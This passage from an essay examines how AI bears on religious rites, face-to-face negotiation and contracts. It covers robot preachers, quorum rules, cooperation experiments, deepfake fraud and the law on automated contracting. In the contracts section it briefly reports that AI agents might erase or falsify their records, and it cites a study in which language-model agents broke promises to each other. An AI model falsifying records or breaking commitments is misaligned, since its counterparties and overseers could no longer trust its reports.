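These visitors were not randomly assigned to a building, and Mindar's audience was less likely to believe in God (39% versus 62%). The difference in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for belief and earlier donations. But the two preachers gave different sermons, and only Mindar's had special effects, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the preacher being a robot.

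The second study was a randomised experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore. For two weeks the researchers randomly assigned each day a robot or a human preacher, and both gave the same sermon from the *Tao Te Ching*. The 239 participating visitors received five Singapore dollars each. Those who heard the robot donated less on average, were less willing to hand out flyers for the temple and were slightly less inclined to pass on the sermon's message. They also rated the temple itself as less credible, so automating the preaching may harm the temple's reputation as well as the preacher's. This is the best of the three studies, but it lasted only two weeks, so a few unusual days could have affected the result.

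In the third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon online. The researchers told some that a preacher had written it and others that an AI program had. In fact, Jackson had written it himself, before ChatGPT existed. Readers rated how committed to their religion they would feel after hearing the sermon at their own place of worship. The "AI" group averaged 5.4 out of 10 and the others 6.4. The "AI" group also thought the author far less capable of thinking and feeling, which seemed to explain why they found it less credible. Because readers were guessing how they would feel at an imagined service, their ratings are weaker evidence than actual donations.

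The three studies support a narrower conclusion than Jackson's claim that "religious leaders need credibility, and robots aren't credible" (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2023). Most of Mindar's audience still donated. All three studies compared a machine with a human preacher, whereas a village without a priest would be choosing between a machine and no preacher. People's views of whether AI can think have probably shifted since 2022, and no comparable field experiment with a present-day system seems to have followed.

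The third study also depended on telling people that a machine had written the sermon, and congregations that aren't told can't discount it for that reason. Around the start of 2023, Rabbi Joshua Franklin read his congregation in the Hamptons a sermon by ChatGPT without naming its author, and they guessed that a renowned British rabbi had written it. By late 2025, more than 41% of the pastors in Barna's survey were using AI for Bible study or preparing sermons.

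A pastor who reads out an AI-written sermon can keep some credibility by visiting the sick and giving away a tenth of his income. But some think writing the sermon is part of a preacher's duty. "To me, the drudgery is part of the point," the theologian Brad East told WYSU (2025), adding that he did not want pastors to preach from scripture they had not studied. Beth Singler, who researches religion and AI, pointed out in the same report that religions have always adopted new technology, including the printing press. Both can be right, because printing spread sermons that preachers had worked on, whereas a chatbot can do that work for them.

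People other than clergy can also set a religious example. Jackson and colleagues cite research finding that people who saw credible religious behaviour in childhood were more likely to be religious as adults, and most children's nearest examples are their parents. A faith could therefore keep credible role models even if its clergy became much less important. Some preachers would object that a sermon does more than inform or inspire. Russell Moore, an evangelical editor quoted in Fortune (2023), thinks that listeners hear a word from God in a sermon, and that a human must deliver such news in person.

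### Acts that only some people can perform

Under Catholic rules, a machine can't say Mass because a priest has to intend to do what the Church does, and only a baptised man can validly become one. Its lack of sincerity can't be what disqualifies it, since the Church holds that a bad priest's Masses are still valid. Augustine defended this position against the Donatists, a North African movement that rejected the sacraments of unworthy clergy. Baptism is less restrictive but still requires a person to perform it. In an emergency, anyone with the right intention can do so, even an unbeliever.

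Catholic rules about which rites can be performed at a distance are separate from those about who may be a priest. *The Church and Internet*, a Vatican document from 2002, states that "there are no sacraments on the Internet". During the pandemic, Catholics could watch Mass on a screen but could not receive communion through it. In December 2020 Cardinal Mauro Piacenza, then head of the Vatican tribunal for matters of confession, said that absolution by telephone would probably be invalid, even though a human priest would be giving it. But Catholics can receive the pope's *Urbi et Orbi* blessing by television, and Church law permits marriage by proxy. The Church therefore has experience deciding which acts require people to be physically together.

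In Jewish law, certain communal prayers require a minyan, a quorum of ten adult Jews, or ten men in Orthodox practice. Rabbi Avram Reisner's *Wired to the Kadosh Barukh Hu* (2001), a responsum, or legal ruling, concluded that ten people could not form a minyan over the internet. The law committee of the Conservative movement, which stands between Orthodox and Reform Judaism, approved it that year by 18 votes to 2, with one abstention.

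Reisner began with the *Shulchan Arukh*, the sixteenth-century code of Jewish law, under which the ten people in a prayer quorum must be in one place with the prayer leader. Somebody outside who shows his face through a window counts, but somebody on the roof doesn't. The rule derives from the biblical command to eat the Passover lamb "in one house" and from the Talmudic sage Rav, who held that the same applied to prayer. People in different cities can't share a lamb, so Reisner concluded that they can't form a quorum either.

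On the other side, a precedent in the Mishnah, an early collection of rabbinic law, allowed a person walking past a synagogue to fulfil the duty to hear the ram's horn by hearing it and paying attention. Medieval commentators reconciled the two rules by distinguishing between forming a quorum, which requires people to be together, and taking part in its prayers, which requires only hearing. Reisner accordingly allowed anyone to join remotely once ten people had gathered in a room. Some rabbis would still not let people fulfil the duty to hear the ram's horn remotely, according to the ruling's conclusions as Hammerman (2008) reproduces them.

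The question became pressing because mourners say the Kaddish, a prayer that requires a quorum to be present. Reisner let a distant mourner say it as long as someone in the room said it too. Rabbi David Lerner describes a woman in Amsterdam who found it hard to say Kaddish there after her mother died, so she joined his congregation's daily service by Skype. Reisner thought that someone in her position could honour her dead this way but would miss much of the comfort, since a voice on a line does not replace "a hand on a shoulder".

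Reisner also asked why the ancient rabbis had required a quorum of ten for some prayers when they could have let everyone say every prayer at home. He suspected that they wanted to make people come together, in which case an online quorum would defeat the purpose. A rabbinical student worried that even remote listening would tempt busy lawyers to stay at their desks. Reisner doubted this would happen on a large scale, because he thought people came mainly for the company.

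In March 2020, when people could not gather in person, Elliot Dorff and Pamela Barmash, who chaired the committee, issued emergency guidance that let rabbis count people who joined by video towards a minyan while the crisis lasted. The movement kept the 2001 ruling. In *Two Methodological Reflections on Rabbi Avram Reisner's 'No-Zoom-Minyans' Teshuvah*, Richard Claman criticised the movement for holding to Reisner's position while accepting Zoom services, though he found such services disconcerting himself. By 2021 the temporary exception had led the movement's rabbis to debate whether video could count in normal times. The Rabbinical Assembly, the movement's association of rabbis, published a defence of meeting in person by Rabbi David Fine, who called his own paper "mitnaggedic", or oppositional, and praised a colleague's more "constructive" one.

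Other branches of Judaism treat the rule differently. An Orthodox answer in The JC's *Can I use Skype to form a virtual minyan* rules out joining individuals online, because the ten men must be in one room, or in two rooms with the leader standing in the doorway between them. Many Reform congregations have not insisted on ten people. The CCAR, the Reform rabbis' association, has said that the quorum "deserves renewed attention", and it drew on Reisner when asked whether virtual presence counts. An essay in *The internet revolution and Jewish law*, a collection edited by Walter Jacob, argues that a community must know why ten people should gather, and not just the traditional answer, before it can judge whether meeting online is enough. Under that approach, the requirement depends on the reasons for it, so better video is more likely to change the rule there than in a community that obeys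 it whatever its purpose.

None of this excludes a robot that is physically present in the synagogue. According to Jewish Vues, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi considered a similar case in the late seventeenth century, when he asked whether a golem, an artificial man that a scholar makes by mystical means, could count towards the ten needed for a quorum. He concluded that it could not. He drew on a Talmudic story in which Rabbi Zeira spoke to such a creature, got no reply and returned it to dust. Ashkenazi reasoned that Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed something so useful if it could have counted towards a quorum.

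A modern AI system would have answered Rabbi Zeira, so the creature's silence is a poor reason to exclude machines today. A better reason is that the quorum consists of people whom Jewish law obliges to pray, and it is hard to see how a machine could come under that obligation. The Conservative committee took a similar position when it voted 18 to 0 for a responsum by Nevins (2019), *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*. Nevins summarizes it in *Artificial Intelligence*, where he says that a human must remain responsible for momentous decisions and that the boundary between human and artificial life must be maintained.

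Some traditions let a machine perform part of a ritual. Tibetan Buddhists hold that turning a prayer wheel, a cylinder with written mantras inside, has an effect like reciting them, and streams, wind and electric motors turn some wheels. In 2017 Lutherans in Wittenberg installed a robot, BlessU-2, that read blessings in five languages. Another robot, Mindar, preaches at Kodaiji with the temple's approval. So the need for a person comes from particular religions' rules rather than from ritual itself. But the donations at Kodaiji suggest that a temple can authorise a machine without persuading visitors to take it as seriously as a monk.

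### Changing the rules, or losing the people

Religions can change their rules about who counts. In 1973, Conservative Judaism's law committee allowed congregations to count women towards the ten people required for communal prayer. Part of the debate was whether women had, or could take on, the same duty to pray as men. Counting machines would raise a much harder version of that question, because women were already members of the community with many religious duties. New religious movements would find it easier, since they could include machines in their rules from the start. In older religions, a denomination that admitted machines would probably lose members to stricter ones, as has happened after other reforms. Doctrinal change is therefore more likely to add some machine-led worship than to end human-led worship.

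The loss of worshippers is a more immediate threat. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who identify as Christian fell from 78% in 2007 to 62% in 2023–24, although the decline had levelled off by about 2020. Most of that fall came before chatbots, but automation more broadly may have contributed. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson et al., 2023) found that religion had declined more in countries and US metropolitan areas with more exposure to robots and AI. The study adjusted for wealth and several other influences, but places that automate quickly differ from others in many ways, and it is difficult to account for them all.

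Attendance at services could fall further as clergy lose their advisory role. A person who takes every question about faith to a chatbot may never get to know a pastor, and so has one less reason to attend. But clergy who spend less time answering questions might spend more with people who are ill or bereaved, and some of those people might return to services. There is not yet good evidence for either effect.

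Rules that require human participants make it hard for machines to take over a rite, but they don't keep the rite going when too few people are available. A synagogue with nine regular worshippers can't count a robot as the tenth person needed for its quorum. The Catholic Church has faced the same problem where priests are scarce. In 2019 bishops from the Amazon region, where some communities go for months or longer without Mass, asked Pope Francis to allow the ordination of respected married men. He did not take up the proposal, and the shortage continued.

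## Negotiating and meeting in person

A company director can close a deal in Singapore over a video call, and the contract will bind her just as firmly as if she had flown there. People who travel to negotiate usually hope that meeting in person will both help them judge whether the other side will cooperate and make cooperation more likely. AI that can imitate faces and voices has given them another reason to meet in person, to confirm the other party's identity.

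### Why talking helps people cooperate

Most research on the effects of meeting in person uses social dilemmas. In these, each person gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off if all act selfishly than if all cooperate.

If people cared only about their own earnings, talking before a one-off game of this kind should make no difference, because nobody enforces what the players say. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analysed 35 years of published prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that pure self-interest usually predicted behaviour badly and was worst at explaining the effect of language. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 effect sizes and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01), a large effect. The effect was 1.21 for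 face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups. The gap between speech and writing partly reflects comparisons between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) cites both reviews for an average gain in cooperation of 40 percentage points when people can meet and talk. The researchers ran an experiment in Amsterdam to find out where the gain comes from. Pairs of participants played a prisoner's dilemma once. Each player earned 8 if both cooperated and 4 if neither did. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 12 and the cooperator earned nothing.

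| What happened before players chose | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| No meeting | 21% |
| Ten seconds together in silence | Only slightly higher |
| Two minutes of talk, without promises | 43% |
| Two minutes of unrestricted talk | 77% |

The researchers attribute about three-quarters of the total gain to players recognising who was likely to cooperate, and the rest to their reluctance to break a promise. Many people will cooperate if they expect the other person to do the same, so a short conversation can remove their reason for holding back. Most players who promised to cooperate kept their word, so a promise was good evidence that a player would cooperate.

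Seeing the other person in silence had very little effect. The players needed to talk, which counts against the idea that being together in person builds trust by itself. People can talk from a distance, but He and colleagues did not test video or text, so their experiment does not show how much of the benefit would remain.

### Does video close the gap?

*Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development* (Bos, Olson and colleagues, 2002) made that comparison with 66 groups of three strangers. In each of 30 rounds, every player had 30 tokens to invest. A token invested alone returned two tokens to its owner, while a token in the common fund returned one to each of the three players, so sharing was best for the group but investing alone was best for the individual. A bonus for the highest earner every five rounds added to the temptation to invest alone. The groups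 held a discussion after every fifth round, either in person, by video, by phone or by text chat.

Groups that met in person cooperated at a high level from their first discussion onwards. Video and phone groups started lower but largely caught up, and their total earnings were not significantly different from those of the groups that met. Text groups earned significantly less than the rest and hardly improved. Cooperation in the video and phone groups was more fragile than in the groups that met, and fell further between discussions, typically after one player broke an agreement and the others retaliated. The researchers were surprised that the video system they had built, with near eye contact and directional sound, did no better than cheap conference phones.

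Later evidence is mostly favourable to video. *The Effect of Virtual Communication Channels on Human Behavior* (Walther 2025) reviews 21 experiments. In one by Brosig and colleagues, groups that talked by video cooperated as much as groups that met in person, and both cooperated more than groups that could only hear each other. Video matched meeting in person in one of Rockmann and Northcraft's games but did no better than text in another, perhaps because the picture refreshed only every three or four seconds. Brucks and Levav found that pairs working by video produced fewer creative ideas than pairs in the same room, but trusted each other just as much in an economic game.

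Communicating by text seems to interfere more with keeping agreements than with making them. Walther describes several trust games, in which one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back. Senders were about as generous after a text chat as after a meeting, but in two of the three experiments recipients returned less after text. In a bargaining experiment, the players who moved second broke their agreements four times as often after text as after video. Anonymity may explain these differences, since players using text often could not reveal who they were.

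The advantage of meeting also depends on whether people who cheat can be punished. Bochet and colleagues, whose work Walther reviews, found that groups cooperated more after meeting than after texting, but not when players could punish those who held back. A company with an enforceable contract and a reputation to protect may therefore lose little by negotiating remotely. Meeting should matter more where no one can reliably enforce an agreement.

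Some of the harm may come from distance itself. In Bradner and Mark's *Why Distance Matters* (2002), people worked with a partner by video or instant messaging. Participants who believed their partner was in a distant city, rather than their own, deceived the partner more and at first cooperated less. Better video may not remove this effect.

### Leaders across a table

Often no court can enforce governments' promises to each other, so leaders have a lot to gain from judging each other's intentions correctly. Many scholars of international relations regard what leaders say at summits as uninformative, because a leader who plans to cheat will say the same things as an honest one. The political scientist Marcus Holmes disputes this in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2013), appealing to mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another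 animal do the same. He thinks people who meet face to face use these neurons to simulate each other's intentions, which gives them an intuition of what the other person means to do. This also helps honest leaders, because the other side can sense that they are sincere.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev are the first case in Holmes's later book, which de Posch (2018) reviewed. In 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire. Later that year NATO's Able Archer exercise simulated an escalation to war, and the alarmed Soviet leadership readied its nuclear forces. The scare convinced Reagan that he needed to deal with his Soviet counterpart in person. After a long exchange of letters, he and Gorbachev met in Geneva in 1985 and then in Reykjavik, Washington and Moscow. In 1987 they signed a treaty to eliminate their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Both men believed their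 meetings had improved relations between their countries.

But leaders often meet because they already want an agreement, in which case the meeting may deserve little of the credit. Even Geneva, the best example for Holmes, has a more mundane explanation. Gorbachev had strong economic reasons to limit the arms race. According to a review in History News Network, the historian David Reynolds studied six summits between 1938 and 1985, considered only Geneva a success, and credited its success to forward planning.

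Munich in 1938 is the obvious case against Holmes, since Neville Chamberlain met Adolf Hitler and still misjudged him. Holmes replies that Chamberlain did sense Hitler's ruthlessness, but ignored it because he was narcissistic and already believed that peace was possible. This may well be true, but if accurate judgments count in favour of the theory and a leader's personality can explain the mistakes, it is hard to see what historical case could count against the theory. Governments also can't rely on sending only modest and open-minded leaders to summits.

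Holmes's explanation in terms of mirror neurons has not held up well. Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022), in *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*, used magnetic pulses to disrupt one mirror neuron region while 36 people looked at pictures of hands and identified either what a hand was doing or why. How much the pulses disrupted judgments about intentions depended on how much they disrupted recognition of the action. Brain scans during the same task showed that identifying intentions depended on other regions, which people use to think about what others have in mind. Even if mirror neurons did reveal intentions, they could presumably do so on a video call, since the participants in this study were looking at still pictures. Leaders might still learn a lot from meeting, by some other means.

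People are also poor at telling when someone is lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined results from 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. They also did better with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see, which counts against the idea that a liar's face gives the lie away.

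There is better evidence that people can judge whether someone will cooperate. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined three new experiments with all known replications of an earlier one and found that after a brief face-to-face conversation, people predicted each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance, even though their partners had an incentive to deceive them. This is compatible with the lie-detection results, because judging whether someone is generally cooperative doesn't require detecting a particular lie.

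Summits are very different, though. Heads of government have years of practice at controlling what they show, and they bargain for states whose policies may change after the next election. They probably learn something useful about each other by meeting, but not enough to justify relying on it over a rival's record or troop movements.

### Who is on the call?

Nearly all the experiments on video assumed that the people on the screen were real. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud, but dropped the suspicion after seeing what looked like the chief financial officer and other familiar colleagues on a video call. They were all deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. The employee made 15 transfers totaling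 HK$200 million, about $25 million, and learned of the fraud only after checking with head office.

Employers now face similar deception from job applicants. In June 2025 the US Justice Department said that North Korean IT workers had used stolen and fake identities to get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. In a survey of 3,000 job candidates by the research firm Gartner, 6% admitted to impersonating someone else in an interview or having someone impersonate them. By August 2025 companies including Google, Cisco and McKinsey were bringing back some in-person interviews, according to The Wall Street Journal.

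Employers had another reason besides impersonation to interview in person. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wanted at least one in-person round to make sure candidates had mastered the fundamentals. A programmer interviewing from home can be who she says she is and still read out a chatbot's answers.

Universities have mainly had this second problem. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales of blue books, the paper booklets in which American students handwrite exams, had risen by more than 30% in a year at Texas A&M University and by 80% over two academic years at the University of California, Berkeley. Some of that growth may have been a delayed recovery from the pandemic, when students took exams at home. Professional examiners have returned to in-person exams more explicitly. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a global accounting body, decided to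 end remote exams from March 2026 except in special circumstances, because it could no longer keep up with methods of cheating.

These decisions show that institutions expect in-person checks to work better, but not how much cheating the checks prevent. Some of these checks don't require people to meet each other. An exam candidate has to be in a room where the examiners control what she can consult, but cameras or a robot could watch her there. A human interviewer matters more when an employer wants to know whether an applicant would get on with the team.

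### Replacing the meeting with a key

Arup could have prevented the fraud without flying anyone to Hong Kong. The employee could have phoned the chief financial officer on a number the company already had. A more systematic method is a cryptographic signature. The officer would sign each payment instruction using a secure device that holds a secret number, called a private key. Anyone with the matching public key could check the signature, but nobody could feasibly forge it without the private key. A deepfake can copy the officer's face and voice from old recordings, but those recordings don't contain the key.

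A valid signature proves only that somebody used the key. That person may have stolen the device, or may be its owner acting under threat. Somebody also has to establish whose key it is, often by comparing a person with their passport, and may have to do so again when the owner loses the device. Cryptographic checks would therefore not end the need to meet in person, but one meeting could support thousands of later transactions.

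They are less useful against people who cheat under their own names. An applicant with a valid digital identity can still get answers from an AI system, or let a friend do the work once hired. Meeting in person is not foolproof either, since a visitor may carry a forged passport or wear an earpiece. But it forces an impostor to turn up and risk arrest, which someone running a deepfake from another country does not have to do.

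AI has clearly strengthened this reason for meeting, although better identity checks may make the effect temporary for payments and other routine business. AI may weaken the older reason, judging what the other side intends. An AI system could study everything a negotiator has said and done in public, and might predict her behaviour better than a rival could after two days with her. Both sides could also leave the bargaining to AI delegates, with no people present. Each side might then judge the other's intentions by testing its delegate or inspecting the delegate's instructions, if the owner allowed that.

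If AI systems replaced human negotiators, governments would still need to judge each other's leaders. An AI negotiator may find terms that suit both governments, but the agreement will still fail if one president intends to break it next year. The negotiator may not know what she intends, and she may not have decided yet. If meeting her reveals anything about how she is likely to act, her counterpart has a reason to meet her even when machines have drafted the whole agreement.

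Diplomats already separate negotiating from meeting in person to some extent. Before a summit of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, officials known as sherpas negotiate much of what the leaders will announce. AI delegates could take over the sherpas' work while the leaders kept meeting. The summit would survive in form, but human control would depend on whether the leaders understood the terms well enough to reject them.

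A visit can also be a credible signal because it takes time and money. He and colleagues suggest that travelling a long way to see a client may show how much the traveller values the meeting. Like condolence visits, such trips should count for more once AI can write the letters. The economist Tyler Cowen is already acting on a similar expectation. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) said he had made about two and a half times as many in-person appearances since GPT-4 came out. But if AI delegates free up a president's week, she gives up less by spending two days at a summit, and her hosts may need other evidence that she is serious.

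## Contract

A contract turns a promise into an obligation that others will enforce. Contracts are why companies, unlike governments, usually can't break their promises to each other without facing a court. If a mill takes a bakery's deposit and never delivers the flour, a judge can order the mill to pay for the bakery's losses, and officials can seize its money if it refuses. The bakery can therefore deal with a mill whose owners it knows nothing about. Companies have long made contracts in their own names, so the parties don't have to be human. It is less clear whether contracts would still work if there were no people behind the companies.

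### Doing business without the courts

Many firms that could go to court hardly ever do. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), the law professor Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 business people and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. One purchasing agent told him, "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business." All ten purchasing agents he asked about cancelling orders expected to be able to cancel freely if they paid for the seller's major expenses, such as scrapped steel. Legally, a buyer who cancelled also owed the seller its lost profit, but all 17 sales staff he asked said they often had to accept cancellations.

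Often the firms had no contract to enforce. Buyer and seller each sent a form with conditions in small print on the back, the two sets of conditions conflicted, and nobody read them. A packaging manufacturer that checked samples of its orders from 1953 to 1956 found that in about 60 to 75% of them, the two sides had not agreed on terms or had not formed a binding contract. This was a risk for the manufacturer because it could not resell packaging that carried a customer's design.

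Firms mostly kept their promises anyway, because a supplier that let a customer down could lose future orders, and purchasing agents gossiped about bad suppliers at trade meetings. Individuals also put pressure on their own companies. A salesman who had known a purchasing agent for twenty years did not want to face him after a late delivery, so he pressed the factory to deliver on time. Firms wrote careful contracts mainly when a deal was long and complicated or when a failure would do great harm, as when an airline bought aircraft.

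Macaulay warned that his sample might be biased, since 17 of the companies made machinery and none made food or textiles. But the court records he cites also suggest that companies rarely sue over contracts. In the 1961 fiscal year, only 2,779 of the 58,293 civil cases filed in US federal trial courts, under 5%, concerned private contracts. The law still matters, because firms may settle on terms that reflect what a court would have decided.

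Even careful contracts leave gaps. Suppose a builder hits rock after a family has paid for half its new house. If the contract doesn't mention rock, the builder can demand more money, knowing the family would find it hard to switch builders. Economists call such a contract incomplete and the builder's tactic hold-up. When a contract doesn't specify what happens to an asset, the asset's owner usually decides. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) summarises the theory Grossman, Hart and Moore built on this point, that ownership affects who is willing to invest in the first place.

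Firms often fill the gaps through what the American law professor Ian Macneil called relational contracting. The economist John Kay, in *Think before you tear up an unwritten contract*, traces the concept to a 1974 article by Macneil and credits Macaulay with the earlier insight that business depends on trust. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain that no court enforces these informal understandings. People keep to them because they want the relationship to continue.

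### When the future is worth enough

A standard model shows when two firms will keep their promises without a court. Suppose the mill and the bakery trade every month. Each earns R in a month when both keep their promises. A firm that cheats earns a larger amount, T, that month. Its partner never trusts it again, so the cheater earns only P, which is less than R, in every later month.

Let w be the weight a firm gives to next month's earnings compared with this month's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A firm has a low w if it is impatient, or if the relationship will probably end soon. If both firms always keep their promises, each expects

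R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

A firm that cheats now expects

T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP/(1 − w).

Keeping promises is at least as good as cheating when R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, w must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. At exactly 0.5, keeping promises and cheating are both worth 6. At 0.8, keeping promises is worth 15 and cheating only 9.

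In the model, the firms don't know which deal will be their last. If they did, each would cheat in the final month. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the month before, or in any earlier month. Macaulay observed that perhaps the most common business contract case to reach the appeal courts was a dealer suing a manufacturer for ending its franchise. This also fits the importance of future dealings, since the dealer had no future business to protect and so had little to lose by suing.

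### How AI changes the calculation

AI could change several of the numbers in this model. The table starts from the same payoffs and changes them in various ways.

| Situation | Smallest w that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.50 |
| Victim takes two months to notice cheating | 0.71 |
| Victim notices after half a month | 0.25 |
| Court makes the cheater pay 1 | 0.33 |
| Cheater finds new partners easily, so P = 2 | 0.67 |
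| Court penalty of 1 and easy replacement together | 0.50 |
| Software makes cheating impossible | 0 |

An AI system that inspects every delivery would detect cheating sooner. If the victim takes k months to notice, the cheater earns T a month until then, and cooperation requires wᵏ to be at least 0.5. The half-month figure assumes earnings build up evenly over the month.

Cheaper drafting lets firms write contracts that cover more events, so courts can penalise more kinds of cheating. An expected penalty of 1 reduces the gain from cheating and lowers the threshold to 0.33. But the same technology helps a cheater find another partner and quickly write a detailed contract with them. That raises P, so the cheater loses less when the old partnership ends. In this example the two effects cancel exactly. AI could therefore improve written contracts while weakening the relationships that firms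 used to depend on.

Good records would counteract this, because new partners could see that a firm had cheated. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents might erase or falsify their records. They also note that it is unclear whether an agent that once broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever.

AI agents may also be able to make commitments that people can't. Hadfield and Koh describe a result by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each side could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and otherwise cheats. Neither side gains by submitting something else, because the other program would then cheat. But each side has to be sure that the program it read is the one that will act, and a modern AI model is far harder to interpret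 than a few lines of code.

A simpler method is for software to hold the money and release it when a condition is met. This works well if the condition depends on a share price. If the money is payment for a new house, the software would need an inspector, human or machine, to judge the plastering.

### Agents that negotiate their own contracts

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents keep promises to each other. Two copies of the same language model each had to cross a small board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One started with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. They could promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. Across six models, players failed to keep an average of 32% of them.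 The rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, a small Chinese model. Some failures may have come from a lack of chips rather than a decision to cheat.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game started. In one version, an AI judge turned the agreement into code, which transferred the chips automatically. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and only 46% with one in ordinary language.

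Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, and on average neither covered quite enough for both players to finish. Players with coded contracts were more willing to trade further to make up the difference. Those with contracts in ordinary language more often refused, usually saying that the contract already gave them what they needed. They treated an incomplete contract as complete, a mistake Macaulay's purchasing agents avoided.

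The models were dated by the time the study appeared, and each played only against a copy of itself, so newer agents may do better. The games were also one-off, so they don't test whether agents would cooperate to protect a long relationship. Wyse and colleagues doubt that agents can easily build the reputation this requires, because an owner can shut one down and start another. So other firms may have to judge the owner's record instead.

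### What the law does with machine-made contracts

American law has long allowed two machines to make a contract. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. The contract binds the people or companies that use the software.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, took a similar approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it or because its terms are in computer code. Unless the parties agreed on another procedure, what a system does counts as the act of whoever uses it for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. In its guide to the model law, UNCITRAL (2025) calls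 automated systems "tools with no independent will or legal personality".

The model law makes an exception for some unexpected actions by automated systems. Suppose a dealer's system offers a new car for one dollar. The buyer can't hold the dealer to the offer if the dealer could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew, or should have known, that the dealer did not expect it.

The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* shows how hard it can be to say what a party knew when both sides are using software. B2C2 traded automatically on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault stopped the exchange from importing prices from elsewhere, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. B2C2's programmer had chosen that price in advance as a fallback for missing market data. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

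Quoine argued that B2C2 had known the buyers were mistaken about the price. In 2020 a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected this. The program followed fixed instructions and had no knowledge of its own, so the judges considered what its programmer had known and intended. They found that he had not set the price to exploit other traders' mistakes, so Quoine had no right to cancel. One judge dissented because he thought any reasonable trader would have recognised an obvious error. UNCITRAL's exception might have helped Quoine, since it also covers what a party should have known.

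Looking to the programmer works less well when an AI model chooses its own price. *Agentic commerce*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, cites the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who doubts that vague instructions to such a system show enough intention to make a contract. But people already give human agents a budget and full discretion, and accept being bound by the result. Businesses can also decide in advance who will bear the cost of errors. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for automated contracts in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, though the European Law Institute has not yet adopted them.

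### More contracts or bigger firms

AI agents will probably make some deals worthwhile that nobody would bother with today. An agent looking for a holiday rental, for example, could bargain with many landlords at once, starting more than a year ahead. Much of the cost of using a market is the human labour of finding prices, negotiating, drafting contracts and checking that the other side complies, as Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist because such costs often make it cheaper to organise work internally than to buy it on the market.

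The total number of contracts may not rise, though. *The Headless Firm* (2026) suggests that firms may shrink as buying outside services becomes easier, although they would keep some work in-house where switching systems is expensive. But Hadfield and Koh see reasons for firms to grow. Large firms are hard to run partly because people communicate slowly and may shirk, and AI agents might do neither. A giant firm could then organise internally much of what separate companies now arrange by contract. Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems, such as floods of automated job applications and sellers who obscure their prices to confuse buyers' agents.

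People may want to keep doing some buying and bargaining themselves. In slides on the same research, Horton and colleagues (2025) mention Kurt Vonnegut's essay about going out to buy envelopes, an errand he enjoyed because of the people he met. That kind of enjoyment could preserve haggling at street markets, but it is a poor reason to expect corporate purchasing departments to survive.

Someone has to be responsible for work, however cheap AI makes it. *Redrawing the AI Map* stresses that a company using AI-supported work may have to defend and stand behind it, even if outside firms produced it. In MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), the researcher Christian Catalini expects the ability to guarantee results to become more valuable as AI makes them cheap to produce. He assumes that people will remain slow at checking the work. Their slowness matters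 less where software can check it, as with mathematical proofs written in a formal language. But a guarantee also requires someone who can pay if the work is wrong.

### Delaware's company without a human manager

Delaware, where a large share of American companies register, may let AI systems run companies that give such guarantees. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (June 2026) would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, whose business an AI agent would manage. The company could make contracts, own property and be sued in its own name.

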